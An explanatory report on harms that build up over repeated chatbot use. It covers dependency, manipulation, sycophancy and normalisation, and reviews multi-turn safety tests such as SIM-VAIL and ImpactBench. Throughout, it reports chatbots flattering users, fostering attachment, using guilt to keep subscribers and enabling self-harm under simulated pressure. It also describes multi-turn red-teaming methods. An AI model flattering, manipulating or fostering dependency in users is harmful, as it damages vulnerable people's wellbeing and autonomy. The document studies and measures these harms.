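# Harms that build up through repeated use of AI chatbots: trust, dependency, manipulation and the normalisation of unsafe behaviour

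## What are interaction harms?

Interaction harms arise from a series of exchanges between a person and an AI system, and cannot be identified from any single reply. Suppose a woman who has just moved to a new city tells a chatbot that she is too tired for a colleague's birthday drinks. It replies that rest matters and it is fine to stay in. A week later she dreads a call with her sister, and it tells her she can ring when she feels ready. When she has a bad day at work, it offers to hear all about it. A kind friend might give any of these answers, and a reviewer who read them one at a time would pass them all. But after four months of similar exchanges most evenings, she no longer sees her colleagues, her sister has stopped ringing, and she confides only in the chatbot.

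The woman is imaginary, but *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this pattern. One supportive reply may be appropriate, but a long run of replies that only ever endorse withdrawal from other people may strengthen an unhealthy reliance. Many other chatbot harms, such as a wrong drug dose or a racist remark, are visible in a single message.

In *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems*, Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2025) use "interaction harms" to mean problems that develop through repeated interaction, including inappropriate attachment to a chatbot, social manipulation and overreliance on its answers. They argue that the usual safety tests miss such problems. Most of these are single-answer tests, which score one reply to one prompt without considering the conversation around it or its effect on the person. A multi-turn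 test follows a system's behaviour over a whole conversation or several.

### Four harms

Trust is a person's belief that a system is competent or well-meaning. It is unwarranted when the system is less capable than the person believes, or serves their interests less than they believe. For example, a man might at first check a chatbot's advice about his blood-pressure pills against the leaflet, then stop checking after it gives him fifty sensible answers about cooking and car insurance. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), a study of how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time, asks whether users trust its advice on health and money as much as its advice on cooking.

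Dependency takes two forms, emotional and practical. In emotional dependency, a person's reliance on a chatbot for comfort or company has become compulsive, exclusive or damaging to their autonomy. They might leave the dinner table to check in with the chatbot and lie awake when the service is down. In practical dependency, a person relies on a chatbot for tasks or decisions so much that they cope worse without it. For example, a manager who used to write her own difficult emails might now be unable to start one alone.

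Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving a person or exploiting a weakness instead of giving reasons. The interaction harm is that the person becomes easier to manipulate with repeated use. For example, a user who is about to cancel his subscription pays for another year after reading that the chatbot will miss him, a message he would have dismissed in his first week.

Normalisation happens when people gradually come to accept as ordinary what they once recognised as unsafe. Ibrahim and colleagues do not list it, but it can build up in the same way. For example, a nurse who would once never have pasted a patient's notes into a chatbot might do it on one busy night, see nothing bad follow, and within months do it on every shift.

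### How a chatbot carries a conversation forward

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that has learned from a vast amount of text to write plausible continuations. Each time the user sends a message, the software gives the model the conversation so far, including the model's own earlier replies, and the model continues it. Earlier turns therefore influence later ones. Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, used this fact in the testing behind *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), in which researchers had new models continue real conversations where older models had flattered the user. A model tends to stay consistent with what it reads as its own words, so changing course at that point is hard, "a bit like steering a ship that's already moving".

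Some products also store notes or extracts from past conversations and add them to the model's input, so something a user confides in March can affect a reply in June.

After the first round of training, developers commonly ask people to score or compare replies, then adjust the model to write more of what people liked. This improves chatbots in many ways, but people often like to hear that they are right, so replies that agree with them can get good ratings. Nguyen and colleagues note that this kind of training can create an incentive to shape what users believe.

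One likely product is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, affirm or flatter the user when this is not warranted. Anthropic gives the examples of a model agreeing, after hearing one side of a quarrel, that the user's partner is "definitely gaslighting" them, and a model calling it a sound decision to quit a job tomorrow with no plan. To measure how common this is, Anthropic had another model grade conversations on whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, gave proportionate praise and spoke frankly. By this measure, Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations in which people sought personal guidance, and in 25% of those about relationships. These figures are estimates because the grader can misjudge, but the gap is large. The higher rate for relationships is also concerning because the model nearly always hears only one side.

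A long exchange with a chatbot can become a feedback loop, in which the person's messages shape the chatbot's replies and those replies shape the person's next messages. Such a loop need not be harmful. For example, a pupil and a patient tutor also shape each other's responses.

Chatbots differ in how far they invite attachment. Companion chatbots, such as Replika and Character.AI, are sold for friendship, romance or emotional support, while ChatGPT and Claude are general-purpose assistants. The two kinds differ partly in relationship-seeking, which is a model's display of personality, feeling and personal interest that invites the user to treat it as a friend or partner. General-purpose assistants can still become companions. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) reports that long coaching or counselling conversations occasionally turned into companionship,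 although the user had not come for that.

### Where use ends and harm begins

People often use "trust", "reliance" and "dependency" interchangeably, which causes confusion. Trust is a belief, while reliance is what a person does with a system's advice or help. The two often go together, but they don't have to. Anthropic reports that some users told Claude they were asking it about legal, medical or money problems because they could not reach or afford a professional. Such users may act on an answer while doubting it. The reverse also happens, when a person thinks highly of a chatbot but still asks a doctor.

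Reliance becomes overreliance when a person follows advice that is wrong or harmful. With factual advice, this is fairly easy to tell, at least afterwards. The same test doesn't work for emotional support, because there is no correct answer to check it against. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a threshold based on intensity would require someone to decide how much emotional support from an AI is too much. They instead ask whether the reliance has become compulsive, whether it shuts out other people, and whether it leaves the AI to make judgments for the person. The definition of emotional dependency above follows theirs.

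Practical dependency concerns how well a person can work without the chatbot. A translator who drafts with a chatbot relies on it. If after a year she can no longer produce a draft of her old standard without it, she depends on it. This is a stricter sense than most people intend when they call themselves dependent. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a national poll of American adults in which 39% of those who use language models said they were growing overly dependent on them for answers instead of thinking for themselves, and 22% said they had felt manipulated. These reports of unease should be taken seriously, but they do not show how many of these people would do worse without the tool, or whether anything had manipulated them.

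Persuasion and manipulation differ in how they work, regardless of whether the result is good. A chatbot that convinces a reluctant man to see a doctor by explaining what his symptoms could mean has persuaded him. If it invents a statistic or plays on his fear of being abandoned to get him there, it has manipulated him, even though the visit does him good. The distinction also suggests how the harms might make one another worse. People who have stopped checking what a chatbot tells them are easier to deceive, and dependency is a weakness that can be exploited. Evidence is needed to establish whether this happens in practice.

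None of these definitions counts frequent use, affection or comfort as a harm. Use usually grows over time. Six months after signing up, ChatGPT users send 50% more messages a day than at the start and have tried twice as many kinds of task, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). A researcher who treated rising use as a sign of dependency would wrongly label many people as dependent when they have just found more things to do with the product.

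Affection is a harder case because it does appear in the stories that end badly. But Nguyen and colleagues argue that attachment to an AI can be meaningful without undermining a person's well-being or autonomy, and they cite research in which some users credit a companion chatbot with easing loneliness or suicidal thoughts. Their own data support separating attachment from harm. They read 114 conversations donated by adult users of Replika and Character.AI, leaving out pure role-play. Of these, 63% contained at least one behaviour relevant to overreliance, a broad category that includes sharing one's private life and treating the chatbot as a real companion. Only 10.5% contained an observable harm linked to the chatbot. The true rate of harm may well be higher, since a transcript cannot show everything that happens in a person's life, but the 63% figure does not measure how many people were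 harmed.

### How many people use chatbots for support or company

More than 1 billion people use ChatGPT, most often for practical guidance, writing and looking for information, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). In a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults, about half used chatbots and roughly a quarter used them daily (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026).

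Far fewer people use chatbots for comfort. Drawing on the same survey, Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* reports that 10% of American adults use them for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship, compared with 42% who use them to search for information. Younger adults are more likely to do so, with one in five of those under 30 getting emotional support from a chatbot, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*. The figures depend heavily on how the question is worded. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) gives a figure of 27% of American adults who are online, but it covers personal, emotional and social use more broadly.

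These figures are shares of people. Support and company make up even smaller shares of what people type into general-purpose assistants. Anthropic classed 2.9% of about 4.5 million Claude conversations as affective, meaning that they were motivated by an emotional or psychological need. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5%. *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a summary from the United Nations University, puts relationships and personal reflection at 1.9% of ChatGPT messages and games and role-play at 0.4%. Requests for personal advice in a wider sense are more common. In about 6% of Claude conversations in a later Anthropic sample, people asked what they should do about matters such as their health, career, relationships or money.

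At 2.5 billion messages a day, even a 1.9% share is nearly 50 million messages. Earlier research that Nguyen and colleagues cite found affective conversations concentrated among a small number of people, and averages over all traffic can hide those people almost completely. The figures for assistants are also a poor guide to services built for companionship. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) studied Character.AI users and found at least one companion-like conversation in the donated chats of 47.8% of those who had named something other than companionship as their main purpose. *Bowling with ChatGPT* found that the companion role was less frequent than others on ChatGPT but rose gradually over the period it covers.

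### Some statistical terms

If a survey finds that loneliness and chatbot use go together, lonely people may be seeking out chatbots, chatbots may be making people lonelier, or both. A randomised trial can help researchers tell which. They assign participants by chance either to use a chatbot in a certain way or to join a control group, which uses a different version or no chatbot. With enough participants, the groups will be much alike in everything else, so the researchers can attribute a clear difference at the end to what they varied.

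They may report that difference in percentage points, which is plain subtraction: a rise from 10% to 15% is a rise of 5 percentage points, though it is also a rise of half. For scores on a questionnaire they often use a standardised effect size, which makes results on different scales comparable. The commonest is Cohen's d, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average:

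d = (average of the chatbot group − average of the control group) / standard deviation

If loneliness scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and the chatbot group averages 2 points more than the control group, d is 0.2. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. An effect of 0.2 is too small to notice in daily life. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one from the chatbot group would be lonelier about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

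Small shifts in an average can matter more at the extremes. Suppose loneliness scores follow a bell curve, and people count as severely lonely if they score more than two standard deviations above the control group's average. About 2.3% of the control group would be severely lonely. If everyone's score rose by 0.2 standard deviations (d = 0.2), the share would be 3.6%, an increase of 1.3 percentage points, or over half as many people again.

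## Why do tests of single answers miss these harms, and what kind of test finds them?

Single-answer tests are cheap, and testers can repeat them exactly on every new model. They suit harms visible in one reply. Ibrahim and colleagues do not dispute their value there, but object that interaction harms can lie in a pattern across many replies, depend on who is reading, and occur in the person rather than in the text. Better prompts and stricter marking do not remove these limits of single-answer tests.

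### Harmless replies that add up

Ibrahim and colleagues call harmful behaviour compositional when each reply looks benign but repeating the same pattern has a worrying cumulative effect. Suppose two assistants each answer 40 messages over several weeks from the same lonely man, who is wondering whether to see other people. Assistant A gives him a reason to stay at home in 30 of its replies, and Assistant B does so in 2. None of the replies is rude or false, and the reasons are remarks such as "you don't owe anyone your evening", which is sensible advice on a night when he has flu. All 80 replies pass a test that scores each one separately, so both assistants score 100%, although A has discouraged him from seeing people 15 times as often as B.

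The assistants differ in how often they discourage contact, which you can't see from a single reply. Stricter marking doesn't help much. If the marker failed every reply that discouraged contact, B would lose marks for sensible advice, such as telling a man with flu to stay in bed. Inspecting a few replies more closely doesn't help either, because a discouraging reply from A reads exactly like one from B.

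Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, define the problem formally and call it conversational risk accumulation. They write a session as S = (t₁, …, tₙ), where each turn tᵢ is a user's message together with the model's reply. The label y(S) is 1 if the session as a whole breaks a safety policy and 0 if it does not. The score g(tᵢ), between 0 and 1, rates the risk of one turn without using any of the others. A session shows conversational risk accumulation if it meets three conditions:

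- y(S) = 1: the session as a whole is unsafe.
- max g(tᵢ) < τ: even the riskiest turn scores below τ, the threshold at which a turn-by-turn filter would act.
- max G(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) ≥ θ: some other score G, which does use the earlier turns, reaches its own threshold θ.

No value of τ solves this problem. Suppose A's 30 discouraging replies consist of two remarks used 15 times each, B makes each remark once, and the man's messages are the same every time. To stop A, the filter has to give at least one of those remarks a score of at least τ, but then it stops B as well. If its designers raise τ to let B through, A gets through too. A filter that kept count could distinguish 30 discouraging replies from 2, but it would no longer be judging one turn at a time.

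The definition fits interaction harms only loosely. Mishra and colleagues mainly had in mind users who split a forbidden request into innocent-looking pieces, so y(S) has a fairly clear meaning, which is whether the user ends up with the forbidden material. Nobody can label the lonely man's 40 messages as confidently, because the right label depends on what he did with his evenings. The third condition also assumes that the risk is visible in the conversation history, but some of it may not be.

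Even when people can see that a conversation contains risk, they find it hard to say when it began. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) reports that human annotators and an automated safety system agreed almost perfectly on whether a conversation contained risk, but less well on which turn it first appeared in.

### Behaviour that appears late

Harmful behaviour can also be absent from a chatbot's first reply and appear only after several turns. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) used AnthroBench, a test for 14 behaviours that make a chatbot seem human, such as claiming to have feelings or a body. A model played the user in 960 five-turn conversations with each of four chatbots from 2024. For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the instances first appeared in turns two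 to five, so a test of first replies would have missed those instances.

This result does not prove that continuing a conversation makes the behaviour more likely. If a behaviour had a fixed 10% chance of occurring at every turn, about three-quarters of the five-turn conversations that contained it would show it for the first time after the opening turn, because four of the five turns come later. Stronger evidence is that a reply with one humanlike behaviour tended to be followed by a reply with another, especially when the chatbot had claimed feelings or a body. Some of this link may come from the topic, since chats about friendship produced more humanlike behaviour than chats about planning a trip.

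Long conversations also make models less reliable at ordinary tasks. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which 15 leading models did about 39% worse on average when they received their instructions over several turns instead of all at once. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations.

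### The person on the other side

Testing a chatbot with a standard set of prompts doesn't account for who might send them. Ibrahim and colleagues say this assumes a "universal" user, although people differ in knowledge, background and state of mind. Advice to cut the weekly food bill is harmless to most people but could be dangerous to someone recovering from anorexia.

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) measured how much the safety of a reply depends on who receives it. They collected replies from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to questions about health and money. Another model rated the safety of each reply from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for a person whose profile a healthcare or finance professional had written. The replies scored about 5, or "safe", for a generic user and 5 to 6 for people with few vulnerabilities. For highly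 vulnerable people, such as someone isolated, ill and in debt, the same replies scored 3, or "somewhat unsafe".

In a second study, Kempermann and colleagues tested whether vulnerable people would get safer advice if they mentioned their circumstances. They added up to five personal facts to each question, choosing either the facts users said they would be most likely to disclose or the facts professionals thought most relevant. Neither choice fully closed the gap. The researchers did not check the rating model against a large set of human ratings, so the two-point drop is a rough figure, but scores fell for all three chatbots and both subjects.

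Repeated use makes this problem worse because the user can change over time. A reply that is safe for a mildly lonely man in January may be unsafe for him in May, after he has stopped seeing his friends.

Even a tester who knew all about the user would still be judging only the chatbot's text. Ibrahim and colleagues note that finding manipulative language in a reply does not show that it changed anyone's decision, and that rating a reply as warm does not show whether it fostered an unhealthy dependence. To find out, researchers have to measure the effects on users. They can ask about beliefs and moods before and after, record what people do (whether they follow the chatbot's suggestion, for instance), or judge the quality of the work that a person and a chatbot produce together. Longer tests still need these measurements, because a transcript of 400 turns contains no more direct evidence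 about the user's life than a transcript of one.

### The SIM-VAIL audit

SIM-VAIL is a large multi-turn test of how chatbots treat people with mental-health problems. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) used it in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* to look for what they call vulnerability-amplifying interaction loops, in which replies that seem supportive reinforce the thinking that makes the user vulnerable. For example, a man with obsessive-compulsive disorder might ask whether he really locked the door. Reassurance calms him for a few minutes, and then he needs to ask again.

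The researchers wrote profiles for 30 imaginary users by pairing five vulnerabilities with six intents. The vulnerabilities were depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment, which involves a strong fear of being abandoned. The intents were what the user wanted from the chatbot:

- agreement with a belief
- reassurance that would let them avoid something
- closeness to the chatbot, or reliance on it
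- help in playing down symptoms
- permission for a risky action, or help with it
- praise for suffering or for an extreme state of mind, as if it were admirable

Claude Sonnet 4.5 played each of the 30 users in three separate conversations with each of nine chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta, 810 conversations in total. It was told to stay in character and steer the chatbot towards a safety failure without directly asking for instructions for self-harm, violence or crime. A conversation ended when Claude judged that the chatbot had failed, or after ten turns. The median length was eight turns.

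Other runs of Claude models then scored the chatbots' behaviour from 1 to 10 on a range of dimensions, 13 of them about mental health. The main dimension was "concerning behaviour", where 1 meant none and 10 meant clearly harmful. The judges scored each conversation as a whole and each exchange separately.

Concern rose as conversations went on, most steeply for users with mania or psychosis. It rose earlier and more sharply when users sought closeness or wanted praise for an extreme state. A statistical grouping of the 810 conversations produced four types of trajectory:

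- **Low risk:** concern hardly rose at all.
- **Gradual escalation:** it built up turn by turn.
- **Early escalation:** it appeared soon after the first turn and stayed high.
- **Recovery:** it rose and then fell.

A test that stopped at the opening reply would have trouble telling a low-risk conversation from one that was about to escalate gradually.

On average, chatbots treated users with psychosis and mania worst, and those with obsessive-compulsive disorder least badly. The intents that drew the worst replies were seeking praise for extreme states, seeking closeness or reliance, and seeking permission or help for risky actions. Requests for reassurance drew the best replies. But the risk also depended on the combination of condition and intent. Praise-seeking, playing down symptoms and seeking closeness were particularly risky when the user had depression, mania or psychosis. When depressed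 users wanted their suffering glorified, chatbots became more likely to enable self-harm. Users with obsessive-compulsive disorder mostly received safe replies, except when they sought closeness or help with a risky plan. Psychologically healthy users with the same six intents drew much less concerning behaviour, so the intents alone do not explain the results.

The chatbots also differed widely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.02, close to the minimum, and GPT-5 came second with 3.02. Grok 4 did worst. Because Claude models had played the users and marked the replies, the researchers repeated the test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 in both roles. Its score rose to 1.9 but was still the lowest. In a separate check, the researchers found that models marked their own output more leniently than other models did, so the small differences near the top of the ranking deserve little weight. Newer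 models generally scored better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. All nine chatbots date from 2024 or 2025.

Twenty-seven doctors rated a sample of the exchanges to check the automated judge's scores. Their ratings correlated with the judge's at 0.49, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and with one another's at only 0.41. The judge was therefore about as reliable as a second doctor, but the doctors often disagreed with one another. They found the simulated users convincing, giving them an average realism score of 4.15 out of 5.

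SIM-VAIL's judge rated each exchange without seeing the earlier ones, so rising scores mean that the replies themselves got worse. This is emergent behaviour, and a test of single answers could catch it if testers sampled replies from late in a conversation. Such a test could still miss the harm from Assistant A, because each of its exchanges might score 2 from start to finish. The average score of a conversation's exchanges correlated closely with the score for the whole conversation (0.87), which suggests that purely compositional harm played a small part in these ten-turn conversations, though it could play a larger part over months.

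Weilnhammer and colleagues also tested whether one bad reply leads to others. In about 500 conversations, they replaced the first reply that scored 7 or more with a safer one, then continued the conversation from both versions. Over the next five turns, the chatbot scored on average about 0.4 points lower after the safer reply than after the original. The effect is small on a ten-point scale, but it did not detectably fade during that time.

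None of these figures estimates how often real users encounter such behaviour. The simulated users were trying to make the chatbot fail, and the researchers tested models without the memory features and extra safeguards of the consumer products. SIM-VAIL shows that chatbots can drift into harmful replies under pressure, and which users they are most likely to fail. It does not measure what happens to those users afterwards.

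### Trials, withdrawal, chat logs and simulations

Researchers have four main ways to study harms that take time to build up, and each is blind to something that another can see.

| Method | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial over weeks | Whether a type of chatbot, or a type of use, changes people on average | Rare harms, and harms slower than the trial |
| Experiment that removes access | How existing users feel and perform without the chatbot | How the need arose, or whether a short disruption has lasting effects |
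| Analysis of real chat logs | What users and chatbots write in ordinary life, including rare cases | What caused a change, and what happened offline |
| Simulated users | How different chatbots respond to the same risky situation | Whether real people come to harm, and how many |

Only the two kinds of experiment give direct evidence that a chatbot caused a change in real people. Trials, however, are somewhat artificial. In *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) point out that people may write differently when they know researchers will read their messages, and that some drop out before the end. If those who feel worst are the most likely to leave, the remaining participants will look healthier than the full group would have. The trials Mitchell and colleagues list lasted three to twelve weeks, which is short for studying a habit that may take a year to form.

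Researchers also can't ethically assign a suicidal teenager to a chatbot that they expect to make things worse, so trials tend to leave out the people clinicians worry about most.

Removing access is the test that best fits the definition of dependency, because it shows how someone copes without the chatbot. At least one experiment has taken AI away from people who use it. The results need careful interpretation, because losing any useful tool is inconvenient. A translator who works more slowly during a week without a chatbot may have lost some of her skill, or she may just be missing a fast assistant. To tell which, researchers need to know how well she worked before she used one. They also need heavy users to take part, and people who can't bear to be without a chatbot may refuse.

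Chat logs avoid both problems, because people wrote them for their own purposes. They are also plentiful enough to contain very rare events. But if a woman's messages grow darker from March to June, researchers can't tell from the log whether the chatbot was making her worse or she was turning to it because her marriage was failing. If she stops writing in July, she may have recovered, switched to a competitor or gone into hospital. Researchers have paired ChatGPT logs with surveys of the same users, which fills some of these gaps. Access is also limited, because companies hold most of the data, and Ibrahim and colleagues warn that the people who chose to share their chats in public collections may not be typical.

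Simulations let researchers study dangerous conversations without endangering anyone and test every chatbot in the same situation. Mitchell and colleagues warn that simulated users tend to become unrealistic as conversations grow longer, can reproduce stereotypes about the groups they imitate, and can't reveal kinds of harm absent from the model's training data.

#### How many people a trial needs

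Some simple arithmetic shows why trials alone will not settle the matter. Suppose researchers expect a chatbot to increase loneliness by d = 0.2, a small effect. They want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. They use a 5% significance level, meaning a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no effect. For two groups of equal size, the standard formula is:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 2 × 7.84 / 0.04 = 392

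The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the bell-curve values for the 5% and the 80%. The trial needs about 390 people in each group, or nearly 800 in total, and more if some drop out. Because the formula divides by d squared, an effect half as large needs four times as many people, or about 1,570 per group. A trial with 50 people per group that finds "no significant effect" is therefore weak evidence that there is no small effect.

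Rare harms are even harder to detect. Suppose that 0.15% of users develop a serious problem. A trial of 1,000 people would have 1.5 cases on average, and a 22% chance of having none. If a badly designed chatbot doubled the rate to 0.3%, a trial would need roughly 15,700 people in each group to detect the difference with the same power and significance level. Yet 0.15% of a billion users is 1.5 million people, so researchers could truthfully report no average harm in a trial of a product that was seriously harming a great many people.

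### Can a test of single answers stand in for a long study?

A developer that releases a new model every two months can't run a three-month trial on each one. Ibrahim and colleagues, despite their case against single-answer tests, reasonably accept that a quick test for a behaviour can serve as a proxy for its effect once experiments on people have linked the two. Similarly, a cholesterol test takes minutes, but doctors can use it to estimate the risk of a heart attack only because researchers followed patients for years to see who had one.

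After measuring chatbots with simulated users in AnthroBench, Ibrahim and colleagues checked the results with real people. They recruited 1,101 people to talk for 10 to 20 minutes with one of two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro, one instructed to show many humanlike behaviours and the other few. People rated the first version as more humanlike, at an average of 4 out of 5 compared with 3.25 for the second. They also described it in more human terms when writing in their own words. The automated test therefore does predict people's impressions after one short chat, but whether those impressions lead to dependency after six months remains to be tested.

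Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, take the idea further. These Microsoft researchers agree that nobody can read psychological harm off one reply, and propose counting risk factors instead. They chose eight. In four of them, the chatbot claims consciousness, emotions, a body or human experiences. The others are:

- encouraging attachment by presenting continued use as meeting the chatbot's own emotional needs
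- presenting itself as better than human relationships, or as a substitute for them
- promising to agree with the user whatever happens
- helping to invade someone else's privacy

A program that needs little computing power screens each reply, and a language model checks the ones it flags. On replies that a person had labelled, this system was right about 86% of the time when it reported a risk factor, and it found about 76% of the risk factors present (both figures are averages over the eight factors). In a set of conversations connected with delusions, several risk factors often appeared in the same reply, and they persisted from one reply to the next far more than chance would predict.

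This partly answers the original objection. A program that reads one reply at a time can supply the counts, and a second step can add them up over a conversation or a year, which would distinguish 30 discouraging replies from 2. Screening makes this practical for very large numbers of conversations. It also focuses on the chatbot's behaviour, which the developer can change, rather than on guesses about the user's mental state.

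The method still finds only what its designers thought to define. Assistant A keeps telling the man that he can stay in, without ever claiming to be better than his friends, and this is not among the eight risk factors. Akpinar and colleagues could add a ninth, but they would have to foresee the behaviour first. They also say that a detected risk factor is not evidence of harm. Nobody has yet shown how many such replies, over what period, make a person worse off. Until someone does, a high count is a good reason to investigate a product, but there is little reassurance in a low one.

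A proxy can also stop working once developers train against it. If a company penalises its model for saying "I missed you", the model may learn other ways to bring people back, and the count of such phrases will fall without any benefit to users. Researchers would need to repeat the human experiments from time to time to check whether the proxy is still linked to harm.

### ImpactBench

When Ibrahim and colleagues wrote, few multi-turn tests existed, and most of those were designed around a malicious user. That has changed. ImpactBench, which Archiwaranguprok and colleagues released in October 2026, is among the broadest of the new tests. Its developers at the MIT Media Lab and several other institutions gathered 809 measures of chatbot behaviour from 26 earlier tests and sets of criteria. Of these, 460 cover good behaviour, such as encouraging users to reason for themselves, and 349 cover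 bad behaviour, such as encouraging excessive use.

For each of the 809 measures, a model wrote three situations, each with a teenage and an adult version. Another model then played the user in a six-turn conversation with each of ten chatbots, which gives 48,540 conversations. At set points the simulated user applied pressure, for example by mentioning an approaching deadline or rejecting the previous answer, and in between it responded freely. A judge model read each whole conversation and decided whether the behaviour was present.

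The chatbots showed the good behaviours in 68.7% of tests and avoided the bad ones in only 53.1%. They did worst on learning and skills, where they avoided the bad behaviours in 16.3% of tests, often because they did a student's thinking for them. Some failures came after an opening reply that would have passed. According to MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, one model began by asking a student for ideas and ended by supplying a thesis, an outline and a complete essay. Another offered a balanced way to think about a job offer, then told the user to turn it down when they pressed for an answer.

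Some scores are hard to interpret. In emotional conversations, the chatbots avoided soliciting further engagement only 1.7% of the time. The figure may be this low because the measure also counts ordinary follow-up questions, and the developers say that several definitions are still under review. The judge's verdict matched the majority view of outside experts in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed, but agreement among the experts ranged from slight to moderate, depending on the measure. Without agreement on where affirmation becomes flattery, people can't give a model a reliable standard for it.

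MIT Media Lab says that the scores come from stress tests and do not estimate how common a behaviour is in ordinary use or measure effects on users. Passing a test of support for independence therefore does not show that a chatbot makes anyone more independent. A six-turn ImpactBench conversation may take only ten minutes, so the test can more easily detect a chatbot that gives way under pressure than one that gradually takes up more of someone's evenings.

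A test that uses several turns can still be flawed. Mishra and colleagues describe an existing set of conversations in which every risky example had three user messages and every harmless one had a single message, so a program that only counted messages could get a perfect score. For their own test, they wrote 1,200 eight-turn sessions and matched every risky session with a harmless one on the same topic.

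### Google's agenda for long-term measurement

Mitchell and colleagues, a team led from Google, want researchers to move from studying conversations to studying months of use. Their August 2026 paper reports no new experiment. In it, they call for measures of how people change as they use a chatbot, datasets that follow the same people over long periods, and training methods that use this information to prevent harm.

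Their main example, a user who mentions depressive thoughts ten times, shows why elapsed time matters. In a single conversation, the mentions may reflect curiosity or an essay on the subject, but spread over ten weekly conversations, they may point to a person in serious trouble. A multi-turn test that counts turns but ignores dates would treat the two cases alike, because the amount of text is about the same. Mitchell and colleagues add that language models are often poor at reasoning about the passage of time, so even a chatbot with all ten mentions in memory may miss the difference.

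Mitchell and colleagues suggest measuring loneliness, well-being, attachment and mental effort with questionnaires that psychologists have already validated. They would treat the chatbot as an intervention, much like a drug, and give the questionnaires to the people who use it. Researchers sometimes give such questionnaires to the chatbots instead, to describe their "personality". Mitchell and colleagues also hope that software could estimate some of the answers from what users write, so that a company could notice a decline early instead of reconstructing it afterwards.

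This last idea has the largest potential benefit and the most serious problems. A person who never mentions loneliness may still be lonely, and scales that psychologists developed mostly in Western countries may misread people elsewhere. If developers trained models to improve the estimated scores, a model might learn to elicit cheerful messages without making anyone happier, which is the same weakness that other proxies have. A system that could recognise a slow decline would also need to keep and analyse months of someone's most private conversations. Mitchell and colleagues suggest technical privacy protections, and consent that users can revise during a study. For now, private companies own most of the long-term records that such research would need.

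## How do repeated conversations become a feedback loop?

A man suspects that his colleagues are leaving him out, and asks a chatbot about a lunch they didn't invite him to. It replies that the snub sounds deliberate. At work the next day he looks for other slights, finds two, and reports them that evening with more certainty than before. The chatbot now has more grievances to respond to, and it agrees more firmly too. If he had closed the app after the first reply, the exchange would probably have had no lasting effect.

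### Three time scales

The loop runs fastest within a single conversation, where the man's suspicion and the chatbot's own earlier agreement both make further agreement more likely.

Habit and memory keep the loop going across conversations. If the man felt better after Monday's conversation, he is more likely to open the app on Tuesday with the same sort of question. Memory features bring notes from his earlier conversations into the new one. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested three memory systems, and the results suggest that these notes may make a model more sycophantic.

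Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, measured this effect with real histories. They had 38 American college students use a chatbot for two weeks, then asked five models for personal advice with and without each student's history. Another model judged whether the advice found any fault with the person asking. When the models received a memory profile of the student, uncritical agreement rose by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change, so memory does not always make a model more sycophantic. Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable even after invented conversations that had nothing to do with the student, which suggests that some of the effect comes from simply having a long history.

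The slowest loop runs across model versions. When developers train a new version on users' ratings, the replies that earlier users liked influence the replies everyone gets. Even a first-time user can then get more agreeable replies.

### How agreement passes for evidence

Imagine a woman who thinks there is a 10% chance that her business idea is a good one, which is odds of 1 to 9. She asks a chatbot about it on five occasions, and it agrees with her every time. She treats it like a frank adviser, who would agree 80% of the time if the idea were good and 40% of the time if it were bad. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, tells her to multiply her odds by 0.8 / 0.4 = 2 for each agreement:

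odds after five agreements = 1/9 × 2⁵ = 32/9

probability = 32 / (32 + 9) = 78%

Her confidence rises from 10% to 18%, 31%, 47%, 64% and finally 78%. But a chatbot that always agrees would have agreed with a bad idea too, so the correct multiplier is 1 / 1 = 1 and her confidence should have stayed at 10%. Her arithmetic was right, and her only mistake was to treat the chatbot's agreement as evidence. If half of its replies had been automatic agreement and half had been frank, and she had known this, the multiplier would have been 0.9 / 0.7, or about 1.29, and five agreements would have raised her confidence to 28%.

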